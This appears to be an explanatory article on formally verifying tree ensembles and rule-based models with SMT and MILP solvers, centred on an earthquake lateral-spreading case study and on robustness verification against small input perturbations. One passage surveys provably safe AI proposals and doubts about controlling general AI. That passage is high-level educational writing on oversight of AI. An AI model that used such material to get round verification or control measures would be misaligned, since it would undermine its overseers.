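# Formal verification of tree ensembles, rule sets and synthesized programs as a substitute for reading them

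## What it means to check a model instead of reading it

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that software or hardware behaves as its makers require. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace its first systematic methods to the late 1960s, when Floyd, Hoare and Naur worked on tiny programs with pen and paper. Aircraft makers now check flight software with automated methods developed from these. More recently, researchers have applied the same tools to models learned from data, including some that one might expect to check by reading.

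A decision tree is such a model. It is a chart of yes-or-no tests ("is the groundwater deeper than 5 metres?") that lead to a leaf, which holds the answer. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained an ensemble of 100 trees to predict where the ground slides sideways in an earthquake. Each tree reaches a leaf after at most five tests, and a person can open the model file and read every threshold and leaf value. But the trees have 2,380 leaves in total, and each prediction adds up 100 leaf values, one from each tree. A person could trace a single prediction by hand in an afternoon, but nobody can keep all the leaves in mind and work out what the model predicts for every possible site.

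Instead of reading the model, we can state one property that should hold at every site and have a program either prove it or find a site where it fails.

### Artifacts and properties

The thing under check, whether a training algorithm or a code generator produced it, is the artifact. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define a decision tree as a function that divides the space of inputs into disjoint sets and returns one fixed output for each set. Their smallest example makes a single test: it returns 1 if x ≤ 0 and 2 otherwise. Suppose a second tree tests another feature, y, and returns 0 if y ≤ 3 and −3 otherwise. Adding the two outputs gives about the smallest possible tree ensemble, with four results:

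| | y ≤ 3 | y > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 1 | −2 |
| x > 0 | 2 | −1 |

In general an ensemble of $B$ trees computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = p\big(t_1(\mathbf{x}) + t_2(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + t_B(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

where $p$ is a final step applied to the sum. In a random forest, whose trees train separately on random parts of the data, $p$ divides by the number of trees. In boosted trees each new tree tries to make up for the errors of its predecessors, and $p$ leaves the sum alone. The training methods differ a good deal, but a verifier only ever meets the finished function and can treat both kinds alike. A classifier adds a convention for turning the number into a decision, such as "predict damage if the sum is positive".

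A rule set is a list of if-then clauses with a way of combining them. A mail filter might add 2 points if a message has more than five links, subtract 3 if the sender is in the address book, and block the message if the total is positive. A programmatic policy is a controller, written as a tree or program, that maps the state of a system to an action. For example, a thermostat policy might switch the heater on below 18 degrees, switch it off above 21, and otherwise change nothing. A policy acts repeatedly on a system that its actions change, so proving that the room never falls below 15 degrees requires a model of how the room loses heat as well as the text of the policy.

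A property is a precise statement that is either true or false of an artifact. "The output never exceeds 2" is true of the two-tree ensemble above. "Whenever x is above 0, the output is positive" is false, because the input x = 1, y = 4 gives −1. An input that violates a property is called a counterexample. Some properties compare several runs of the model, so their counterexamples are pairs or longer tuples of inputs. The usual example is monotonicity, which requires that raising one feature, with all others fixed, never moves the output the wrong way. If raising y should never lower the output, the inputs (1, 3) and (1, 4) form a counterexample, because the output drops from 2 to −1.

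Robustness requires that no change to an input within a stated distance alters the prediction. Researchers usually check it as a local property, which concerns only the inputs near a given one. The toy ensemble is robust to any change smaller than 2 in either feature around x = 5, y = 0, but not around x = 5, y = 2.5. A global property covers all inputs in a domain. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also write robustness as a global property, but no ensemble with two different outputs can satisfy it over a continuous range of inputs, because some pair of inputs always lies just either side of a threshold. Ensembles can satisfy other global properties, such as monotonicity and the fairness requirement that a sensitive feature never affects the decision. Urban and Miné argue that safety-critical uses call for global properties more than local ones.

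A specification consists of the properties someone checks an artifact for and the assumptions they make about its inputs and environment. A proof applies only when those assumptions hold. Kumar's proofs, for example, apply only to groundwater depths from 0.37 to 6.05 metres.

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it settles every question it receives. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that no tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether the program is correct. As Urban and Miné put it, toolmakers therefore have to give up full automation, completeness or generality. Giving up generality matters little for tree ensembles, because a finished ensemble has no loops or memory, and a tool built for such simple functions can be automatic, sound and complete. However, many verifiers treat numbers as exact reals while the deployed model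 rounds them, so a proof may not hold for the deployed model when an input is very close to a threshold.

### What the solvers do

The usual kind of tree suits automatic proof because it divides the input space into boxes with a constant output on each. Each test compares one feature with one threshold, so every cut runs parallel to an axis and each leaf corresponds to a box. Combining many trees produces smaller boxes, but there are still finitely many, and the output is still constant on each. A binary tree has one test fewer than it has leaves, so Kumar's 100 trees contain 2,280 tests. In the worst case, these tests would have 2,280 distinct thresholds spread evenly over the model's four features, which would cut the space into 571⁴ boxes, or about 106 billion. That is too many for a person to read, and a solver needs a way to avoid checking them one by one.

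An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either returns values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check a property of a model, one gives the solver a formula that describes the model and negates the property. For the false claim about the toy ensemble, the formula would require x > 0 and an output of 0 or less. Since x > 0 fixes the first tree's output at 2, the second tree must return −3, which requires y > 3. The solver can therefore return x = 1, y = 4 as a counterexample. For the true claim, the formula would require an output above 2. No combination of leaves produces one, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable", which proves the claim.

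In larger cases, the solver first treats every comparison as a yes-or-no variable and picks a combination of answers that fits the logic of the formula. An arithmetic routine then checks whether any real numbers could produce that combination. For example, if one tree tests x ≤ 0 and another tests x ≤ 5, no number can give "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The solver records this clash and skips every later combination that contains it, which can rule out an enormous number of them. For the formulas that tree ensembles produce, with linear comparisons over real numbers, the search always ends by either finding numbers that satisfy the formula or showing that none exist.

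A MILP ("mixed-integer linear programming") solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let $a$ be 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if y > 3 and 0 otherwise. The toy ensemble's output is then $1 + a - 3b$, and further linear constraints tie $a$ and $b$ to the features. The solver finds that the maximum is 2, which proves that the output never exceeds 2. It first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its optimum is at least as good as the true one, so it serves as a bound. The solver then splits the problem in two ($a = 0$ and $a = 1$, say), bounds each half, and discards any half whose bound is no better than a solution it has already found. Because it optimizes, MILP is the natural tool for questions of degree, such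 as the smallest change to an input that flips a prediction.

Neural networks are harder for both kinds of solver. Urban and Miné wrote in 2021 that exact methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and that researchers had at first skipped single decision trees as too easy to be interesting. For ensembles, however, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size.

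### Tests and explanations

Testing runs the model on finitely many inputs. If a property fails on one input in ten thousand, a thousand random tests will miss the failure about nine times in ten (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Real test sets often do worse than this where it matters, because they tend to come from the same data as the training set and have the fewest examples where the model had least to learn from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that conclusions drawn from tests also depend on the world staying as it was during the tests. A self-driving car's record over a million miles may stop being informative once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. One advantage of testing over proof is that a person can recognise an output as plainly wrong without having defined "wrong" beforehand.

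Feature-attribution methods are easy to confuse with verification because they are also meant to explain something about the model's logic. The best known, SHAP, divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Kumar cites a proof by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. The more basic problem is that even a correct attribution doesn't show whether a prediction breaks a rule. At one site where Kumar's model broke a written rule about groundwater depth, SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four features. The ranking was a reasonable account of how the model reached its prediction, but it gave an engineer no reason to suspect a violation.

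### The substitution claim

If solvers can settle such questions over all inputs, perhaps nobody needs to read the artifact at all. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The artifact is too large for a person to read with understanding.
2. Its form makes the property decidable, so that a solver can prove it or return a counterexample.
3. The property is short enough for a person to understand.
4. The property captures what a reader of the artifact would have looked for.
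5. So a proof of the property can stand in for reading the artifact.

Decidability is the least controversial of these steps for tree ensembles, though a decidable question can still take more computing time than anyone has. The argument depends most on the property matching the reader's concerns. Someone reading a model may notice a feature that shouldn't be there, or a leaf value that makes no sense, without having planned to look for either, whereas a proof covers only what someone thought to write down. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, whose tool checks robustness and whether outputs stay within a stated range, warn that these two properties together are generally not enough to ensure safety. Readers miss things too, though, and with 2,380 leaves, the realistic alternative to proving a few properties is usually not reading the model at all.

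The argument also relies on the solver being right. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the model on it, as Kumar did with every one the solver returned, but a result that no counterexample exists cannot be checked this way. One remedy is to require the solver to produce a proof that a second, much simpler program can check.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base the most ambitious version of the claim on this remedy. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and the paper cites a checker for the formal language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They would therefore let AI discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proof, but never write the proof-checker. Humans would control the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the workings of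 neural networks too messy to verify, so the deployed systems would generally be ordinary code that embodies what the networks learned. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence because, in their view, computers have finitely many states, so a safety property that has no proof must have a violation, which a capable adversary may well find.

Dalrymple and colleagues generalize the idea into a framework with three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a strict proof. They write that it holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and give the top grade to proofs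 concise enough for a human to read. In a footnote, they waive that requirement for formal proofs, reasoning that people need to understand only the simple checking program, not the system or the proof.

People still have to read the specification and the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have humans understand both. They acknowledge that both can be hard to get right. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm, but a robust rule that a chatbot never gives "harmful" advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a system optimizes for it. Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for a one-in-a-thousand error and a thousand steps. They reply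 that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those assumptions.

Others doubt that the programme can succeed at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computation. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. These objections concern general intelligence acting in the world, and they apply much less to a classifier with four numerical inputs. Checking a property that relates only a tree ensemble's inputs and outputs requires no model of physics and is often computationally feasible. Even for the small classifier, though, the property may not capture what a careful reader would have wanted to know.

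## An earthquake-damage classifier checked against four written rules

Kumar's earthquake model is a good test of whether proof can replace reading, because researchers have also examined models of the same data by other means. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje used SHAP to explain a set of boosted trees in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (2024). In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), they read a simpler model curve by curve and corrected it by hand. Kumar's solver study covers both kinds of model.

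In an earthquake, loose wet soil can briefly behave like a liquid. It may then slide towards a nearby riverbank or other open face, which engineers call lateral spreading. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. Remote-sensing images show how far the ground moved, and a site counts as spreading if the ground there moved more than 0.3 metres. Of these sites, 3,055 spread and 4,236 did not, so a model that always predicted no spreading would be right 58 per cent of the time.

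The models in the solver study use four features: groundwater depth $w$ in metres, distance $\ell$ to the nearest open face in kilometres, slope $s$ in per cent, and peak ground acceleration $p$, which measures the strongest shaking as a multiple of gravity (written g). The first model is the ensemble of 100 boosted trees, trained with a library called XGBoost. The second is an explainable boosting machine, which computes its score as

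$$f(w,\ell,s,p) = \beta_0 + f_w(w) + f_\ell(\ell) + f_s(s) + f_p(p) + f_{w\ell}(w,\ell) + \dots + f_{sp}(s,p)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, each term with one feature is a curve, and each term with two features is a surface. With four features there are at most four curves and six surfaces, so a person can plot and inspect every one. Both models predict spreading when the score is above 0, which means a probability above 50 per cent.

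### The four rules

Kumar wrote down four properties that the score $f$ should have at every possible site:

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | Where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, do not predict spreading | $w > 5 \Rightarrow f(w,\ell,s,p) \le 0$ |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score | $p_1 \le p_2 \Rightarrow f(w,\ell,s,p_1) \le f(w,\ell,s,p_2)$ |
| C | Far from an open face and under weak shaking, do not predict spreading | $\ell > 2.5 \wedge p < 0.35 \Rightarrow f(w,\ell,s,p) \le 0$ |
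| D | The same as C, but only on nearly flat ground | $s < 0.1 \wedge \ell > 2.5 \wedge p < 0.35 \Rightarrow f(w,\ell,s,p) \le 0$ |

The thresholds come from engineering studies and local records. Earlier research found that liquefaction has little effect at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 or 4 metres, so 5 metres is a cautious limit. In Christchurch, no documented spreading reached 2.5 kilometres from an open face, and the weakest shaking at a confirmed spreading site was 0.37 g. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar includes D as a diagnostic, to check whether a model that breaks C does so even where ground conditions make movement least likely.

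All four rules apply within a box of inputs that covers all the data except two outlying sites. Parts of that box are almost empty: only four training sites meet the conditions of rule C, and only one of these meets the conditions of rule D. None of the four spread. The model therefore had very little chance to learn rules C and D from examples, which is a good reason to check them.

XGBoost and the additive-model library can both enforce rule B during training with a monotone constraint, which prevents the score from falling as a chosen feature rises. The constraint can't enforce rule A, because it controls the direction of a feature's effect, not the level of the score. A model's score can fall steadily as groundwater gets deeper and still be positive at 5.01 metres if the river is close enough and the shaking strong enough.

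### From trees to a formula

To check a rule, Kumar translates the whole ensemble into one formula:

1. Turn each tree into nested if-then-else expressions. A test on a feature becomes If(test, left branch, right branch), and a leaf becomes a number.
2. Add up the expressions for all the trees, together with the constant $\beta_0$.
3. Negate the rule. For rule A, the negation is "some site with groundwater deeper than 5 m has a score above 0".
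4. Ask an SMT solver for values of the four features that make the negated rule true.

Kumar works through a miniature case with two trees:

$$h_1 = \text{If}(w < 2.5,\ \text{shallow},\ \text{deep})$$

Here "shallow" stands for $\text{If}(p < 0.42,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$ and "deep" stands for $\text{If}(p < 0.42,\ -0.1,\ 0.05)$. The second tree has a single test:

$$h_2 = \text{If}(\ell < 1.0,\ 0.2,\ -0.3)$$

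To check rule A, the solver looks for a site with $w > 5$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. Since $w > 5$ rules out $w < 2.5$, the first tree can only return −0.1 or 0.05. It returns 0.05 if the shaking is at least 0.42 g, and the second tree returns 0.2 if the river is less than a kilometre away. The solver can return a site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, the river 0.5 kilometres away and shaking of 0.45 g. The score there is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, or a probability of about 56 per cent, so the model violates rule A.

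One counterexample doesn't show how far the fault extends. The miniature model predicts spreading at every site within a kilometre of the river, whatever the groundwater depth, but an engineer who saw only this site might blame the strong shaking. Under weaker shaking the score would be −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the model would still predict spreading.

The expression for the full ensemble has the same form, with 2,380 leaf terms. The expression for an explainable boosting machine is much longer, because the model stores its curves and surfaces as finely divided lookup tables. After merging neighbouring entries with equal values, Kumar still needed about 2,900 if-then-else nodes for the curves and 23,400 for the surfaces.

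Two details of the translation can make a proof worthless. The first is rounding. XGBoost stores numbers in 32 bits, which turns a threshold of 0.42 into roughly 0.419999987. An input of 0.41999999 is below 0.42, so a solver using the unrounded threshold would take the left branch. XGBoost rounds the input to the same stored number as the threshold and takes the right branch, because the input is no longer smaller. Kumar converts both thresholds and inputs to 32-bit values. That fixes the comparisons, but 32-bit addition also rounds, so a proof with only a tiny margin below zero would still be suspect.

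The other detail is the constant $\beta_0$, or base score, which XGBoost stores separately from the trees. According to the XGBoost documentation page *Intercept*, recent versions estimate it automatically from the training data and report it as a probability, whereas the leaf values are in log-odds. For a base score of 0.42, roughly the share of Christchurch sites that spread, the amount to add is ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32. Leaving the constant out would raise every score by 0.32, and adding 0.42 directly would raise it by 0.74. Some of the violations that Kumar found had scores below 0.2, so an error of this size could easily produce a false violation. Running the real model would expose a false counterexample but would not reveal that a proof was false.

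### Two copies of the model

Rule B compares two predictions, so one copy of the model in the formula isn't enough. The solver has to look for a groundwater depth, a distance, a slope and two levels of shaking $p_1 \le p_2$ such that

$$f(w,\ell,s,p_1) > f(w,\ell,s,p_2)$$

Within a second, the solver found a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the ordinary boosted trees' score by 0.15. Proving that no such site exists is much harder. When Kumar retrained the trees with monotone constraints, the solver took 480 seconds to prove rule B directly.

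A shortcut reduced this to 0.6 seconds. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum of their outputs can't fall either. Kumar therefore used the solver to check each of the 100 trees separately, and it proved that the property holds for all of them.

The tree-by-tree check can prove rule B, but failing it doesn't mean the rule is violated. Suppose two trees each have a single split, at 0.45 g. When shaking passes that threshold, the first tree's output rises by 1 and the second's falls by 0.5. Their sum rises by 0.5, so the pair satisfies rule B even though the second tree fails the check. After such a failure, the slower two-copy check is needed to determine whether the rule holds.

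Kumar's constrained trees passed because XGBoost enforces the constraint within each tree as it builds it. The proof mostly confirms that XGBoost applied the requested constraint correctly. That is worth checking, since libraries have bugs, but it reveals little unexpected about the model.

The same limitation affects the explainable boosting machine. The shaking curve of the unconstrained version has 272 segments that break rule B, but they don't prove that the whole model breaks it, because the surfaces might compensate. Kumar got more direct evidence from a sampling experiment that varied the shaking across 120 site profiles. For unconstrained models of this kind, the score failed to rise steadily in 116 of them. Sampling was sufficient here because a single real drop refutes a rule about all sites.

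### What the solver found

Kumar checked five models in detail:

| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees, monotone in water depth, distance and shaking | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
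| Explainable boosting machine, monotone in shaking | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine, monotone in all four features | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Each check on the unconstrained boosted trees finished within a second, and the trees failed all four rules. Checking rule C on the unconstrained explainable boosting machine took 1,331 seconds (about 22 minutes), and Kumar had to use a specialized solver. That model is meant to be readable because a person can look at its curves and surfaces one at a time, but the rules concern their sum, so the solver has to search through combinations of some 26,000 nodes.

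A human reader is also likely to miss a violation that arises in the sum. At one site 5 metres from the river, with groundwater at the 5-metre limit, the unconstrained explainable boosting machine gave an 84 per cent probability of spreading. Its groundwater curve lowered the score there, as it should, but distance, slope and shaking together outweighed it. Someone could inspect the groundwater curve and find nothing wrong at that depth, even though the model breaks rule A.

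Kumar proposes a loop of training, checking, fixing and checking again. The first pass over the boosted trees found four violations. Kumar then retrained with monotone constraints on groundwater depth, distance and shaking. The second pass proved that the model satisfied rule B but found new counterexamples to the other three rules. In one, the river was 11 metres away and the groundwater was 5.014 metres deep. A person chooses each repair in this loop, while some other systems feed the counterexamples back into training automatically.

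The explainable boosting machine with constraints on all four features came closest to passing. It failed only rule A, at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres, with a probability of 50.3 per cent. A solver returns any counterexample it finds, not necessarily the worst one, so the worst violation has a probability of at least 50.3 per cent. This counterexample has a slope of 2.5 per cent and shaking of 0.46 g. If the constraints hold, raising these to the top of their ranges (10.5 per cent and 0.57 g) can't lower the probability and may well increase it. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support Kumar's description of the failure as a thin margin.

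The same reasoning gives a check that needs much less computation. A model that is monotone in every feature reaches its highest score over a box of inputs at one corner of the box. For rule A, that corner has groundwater just deeper than 5 metres, zero distance to the river, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. Once the model is known to be monotone, a single prediction at this corner shows whether it satisfies the rule, without a solver.

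### Grids, explanations and curves

Ordinary testing can miss such violations. Kumar tested rule C on the unconstrained boosted trees with evenly spaced grids. The finest grid, with 200 values per feature, required 1.6 billion predictions, took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violation lies in a strip about 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the river, where the slope is below 0.05 per cent. The grid points were about 16 metres apart in distance from the river, and none fell inside the strip.

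An even grid is a weak comparison, though, because software testers routinely try values just past a limit, and a test at 2.501 kilometres on flat ground could have hit the strip. A violation this narrow, at a probability of 54 per cent, also matters little to an engineer. A stronger argument for the solver is that nobody has to guess where to look. The violations of rule A were also not confined to a strip. Kumar moved the groundwater limit in half-metre steps from 3 to 6 metres, and the unconstrained trees broke the rule at every setting.

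At the site where SHAP ranked groundwater last, the model broke rule A with much more confidence, giving a 91 per cent probability of spreading. Groundwater was 5.65 metres deep, the river was 1.21 kilometres away, the slope was 4.86 per cent and the shaking was 0.51 g. SHAP attributed +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and only −0.12 to groundwater.

Kumar argues that an engineer would find the prediction reasonable, given a nearby river, strong shaking and a steep slope. But the river was 1.21 kilometres away, which isn't very near. Hsiao and colleagues found in 2024 that distance to the river pushed predictions strongly towards spreading below about 175 metres and strongly against it beyond 1.71 kilometres. An attentive engineer might well have questioned a large positive contribution at 1.21 kilometres, although this would not have led directly to the groundwater rule.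 Groundwater ranked low because the model gave it too little weight, which is also why the model broke rule A.

A solver can also produce explanations. Kumar describes a method that starts with all the features of a site fixed at their actual values and then frees them one at a time. A feature stays free if the solver proves that no value of it can change the prediction. The features still fixed at the end are enough to guarantee the prediction. In the two-tree example, a distance of 0.5 kilometres is enough by itself, because the score stays positive for every groundwater depth and every level of shaking. An engineer can conclude that groundwater depth does not affect the model's prediction near the river, which neither the counterexample nor a ranking of features would establish.

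SHAP works better when one looks at many sites together. In 2024, Hsiao and colleagues used it to find that strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. This approximate explanation raised a suspicion that Kumar's solver made precise two years later by producing a counterexample to rule B.

In the 2026 study, Hsiao and colleagues read the curves of their explainable boosting machine and found a fault that all four rules miss. The model lowered its score for spreading where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres down. It should have done the opposite, since shallower groundwater leaves more of the soil wet enough to liquefy. They traced the error to the training data, where only 21 sites had such shallow groundwater and only two of those had spread. Rule A concerns groundwater deeper than 5 metres, and no other rule mentions groundwater, so a model could pass all four and still have this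 fault. Once someone has seen the fault, they can write a fifth rule, that deeper groundwater never raises the score, and have a solver check that too.

Their repair shows why it helps to follow reading with a proof. They replaced the curves for groundwater, distance and shaking with ones that run in the expected direction. They also changed parts of the three surfaces that combine those features, including about 12 per cent of the cells in the surface for groundwater and shaking. They did not change the surface for elevation and shaking, which had been the most influential part of the original model. This procedure does not guarantee that the total score now rises with shaking at every site, but a solver could determine whether it does.

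### Where the accuracy went

The constrained models are much less accurate. Always answering "no" would be right 58 per cent of the time. The unconstrained boosted trees improve on that by about 24 percentage points, and the constrained ones by about 11. For the explainable boosting machine, constraining all four features reduces the improvement from about 22 points to 9. Kumar trained 33 variants in total, and none was both more than 80 per cent accurate and fully compliant with rule B on the sampled profiles.

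Most of this loss seems to come from rule B. Constraining shaking alone took the explainable boosting machine from 80.1 to 70.5 per cent, which is 9.6 of the 12.9 points it lost under full constraints. The other three rules could be met with almost no loss. Kumar mentions clamping the output, which would mean adding a line of code that returns "no spreading" whenever the conditions of rule A or C hold. None of the four training sites covered by rule C spread, so the line would cause no errors on those. Sites with deep groundwater are also rare. In the 2024 version of the data, only 117 of 6,505 had groundwater deeper than 3.7 metres. Adding this line to the constrained boosted trees would satisfy all four rules, because capping the score at zero in these regions doesn't undo its monotonicity in shaking. However, the model would behave exactly as before at 4.99 metres, and a reader who cared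 about the physics would have little reason to trust it more.

Rule B is harder to judge because the Christchurch data contain the pattern it forbids. Hsiao and colleagues reported that 83 per cent of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g did not spread. Location explains at least some of this. Among sites with shaking between 0.47 and 0.50 g, 84 per cent of those more than 4 metres above sea level did not spread, compared with 42 per cent of the lower ones. The higher sites were also farther from the river. The models in Kumar's study have no elevation feature, so they may be using strong shaking as a sign that a site is on higher ground.

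Rule B rests on a physical argument about a single site, that the same ground should be no less likely to spread if it shakes harder. But the formula compares two inputs with the same groundwater depth, distance and slope, and in the data two such sites can still differ in elevation or soil. The one that shook harder may therefore be less likely to spread. A model that estimated the frequencies in this dataset perfectly could break rule B even though the physical argument is correct.

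Hsiao and colleagues suspect in their 2026 study that soil type is the missing factor, but their earlier results complicate this explanation. In 2024 they added four soil measurements, taken by pushing an instrumented cone into the ground, to the boosted trees' inputs. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2 to 82.8 per cent, and the odd relation between shaking and risk remained. The four measurements may summarize the soil too crudely.

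Some of the data may also be wrong. In one cluster of sites with moderate shaking, the images showed sideways movement, but field records described minor liquefaction with no apparent sideways movement. For another group, Hsiao and colleagues measured the distance to the Avon River and ignored a smaller stream nearby. One of those sites was listed as 2.1 kilometres from the river, yet it spread by 0.388 metres. Errors like this affect rule C as well as the model. An engineer who writes "far from an open face" means the real distance, but the solver checks the number in the distance column. If that number is too large, a prediction that breaks the rule could be correct.

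The training methods may also account for part of the loss. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the constraints can produce unnecessarily shallow trees under two settings that reduce the set of possible thresholds. The explainable boosting machine has a different problem. Its developers reported in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion, that constrained models tend to reproduce the forbidden pattern through correlated features. In the GitHub release *Version 0.6.0* (2024), they added constraints during training but still recommended correcting the curves afterwards. A model can therefore pass rule B and still show some of the forbidden pattern in how it uses distance or slope.

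Correcting the curves by hand seems to reduce performance less than constraining the model. The edited model of Hsiao and colleagues dropped 4.9 points, from 79.9 to 75.0 per cent, although Kumar puts the loss at about 10 points. The comparison is rough because the edited model also uses elevation and has not been proved monotonic.

Accuracy figures count a correct prediction even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, which matters at site 2639. The site is 90 metres from the river and experienced shaking of 0.52 g, but the ground did not spread. The original explainable boosting machine predicted this correctly, mainly because it gave the combination of distance and shaking a score of −3.7. The edited model gave the same combination +3.2 and wrongly predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues think the original model was right for the wrong physical reason, and they prefer the edited model's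 reasoning.

Whether they are right to prefer it depends on what the model is for. For filling in missing sites from the 2011 earthquake, the unconstrained model's shortcut is useful and rule B throws away information. In a future earthquake, the strongest shaking may fall on low ground by the river, where the shortcut would make the model underestimate the danger. Kumar tested every model on a random fifth of the sites from the 2011 earthquake, so the test set contains the same link between shaking and higher ground as the training set. The boosted trees' 13-point drop is therefore a real loss for filling in missing sites, but judging the models for use in future earthquakes would require comparing them on data from another earthquake.

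## Proving that small input changes cannot flip a boosted-tree prediction

Kumar's four rules came from engineers' knowledge of groundwater and earthquakes. For many models, nobody can write such rules. A boosted-tree model that classifies handwritten digits may take the brightness of 784 pixels as its features, and there is no established rule for how bright the 412th pixel of a 6 should be. Robustness is easier to specify because it needs only an example and a distance. If the model correctly classifies an image as a 6, it should still do so after a change too small for a person to care about. This property matters most where someone gains from a wrong answer, such as a spammer who edits a web page until it gets past a filter.

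### The smallest change that flips a prediction

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the robustness of a model $f$ at an input $x$ by the size of the smallest change that flips its correct prediction $y_0$:

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y_0$$

Here $\delta$ lists the change to each feature, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of those changes. If $r^*$ is 0.05, every feature can change at once by less than 0.05 without changing the prediction. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is a twentieth of a feature's range. Distance can also be measured in other ways, such as by counting the features that change, and a model can be robust by one measure but not by another.

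An attack is a program that looks for an altered input with a different prediction. If it finds one at distance 0.07, then $r^*$ is at most 0.07, though the attack may have missed a closer one. If a verifier proves that no change up to 0.01 flips the prediction, then $r^*$ is at least 0.01. These two bounds can be far apart. On one of Chen and colleagues' digit models, an existing attack found flips at an average distance of 0.070, while the exact average was about 0.011, so the attack alone overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about six.

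Many verifiers only check whether any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a different prediction. Researchers can gradually approach $r^*$ by repeating the check with a larger $\varepsilon$ after each proof and a smaller one after each failure. Chen and colleagues do this ten times per input. To summarize a whole test set, researchers usually report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change up to $\varepsilon$ flips the prediction.

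### An exact answer from integer programming

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) shows how to compute $r^*$ exactly with a MILP solver. A two-tree ensemble with one feature, $x$, illustrates the method. Tree 1 returns −2 if $x$ is at most 0.5 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 returns +1.5 if $x$ is at most 0.3 and −2 otherwise. At $x = 0.4$, both trees return −2, so the score is −4 and the prediction is negative.

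The encoding has one binary variable for each test: $p_1$ is 1 if $x \le 0.3$, and $p_2$ is 1 if $x \le 0.5$. It also has one variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Call these $a_1$ and $a_2$ for tree 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for tree 2. The whole problem is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & 0.1\,p_1 + 0.1\,(1 - p_2) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & p_1 \le p_2 \\
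& a_1 + a_2 = 1, \quad a_1 = p_2 \\
& b_1 + b_2 = 1, \quad b_1 = p_1 \\
& -2a_1 + a_2 + 1.5\,b_1 - 2b_2 \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the distance from 0.4. To get to 0.3 or below, $x$ must move by at least 0.1, and to get above 0.5 it must move by a hair more than 0.1. Only the nearest edge of each interval matters, because the score is constant inside it. The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ records that a number at or below 0.3 is also at or below 0.5. The next two lines make each tree use exactly one leaf, the one its test selects. The last line requires the prediction to flip. (MILP solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so a score of exactly 0 counts as a flip here.)

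The last line is true only when $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, which gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. This setting requires a number both below 0.3 and above 0.5, which the first constraint rules out. The solver therefore reports that the problem has no solution, which proves that no change of any size flips this prediction. If tree 2 returned +2.5 instead of +1.5 on its lower side, $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ would give a score of +0.5, and the solver would return a smallest change of 0.1.

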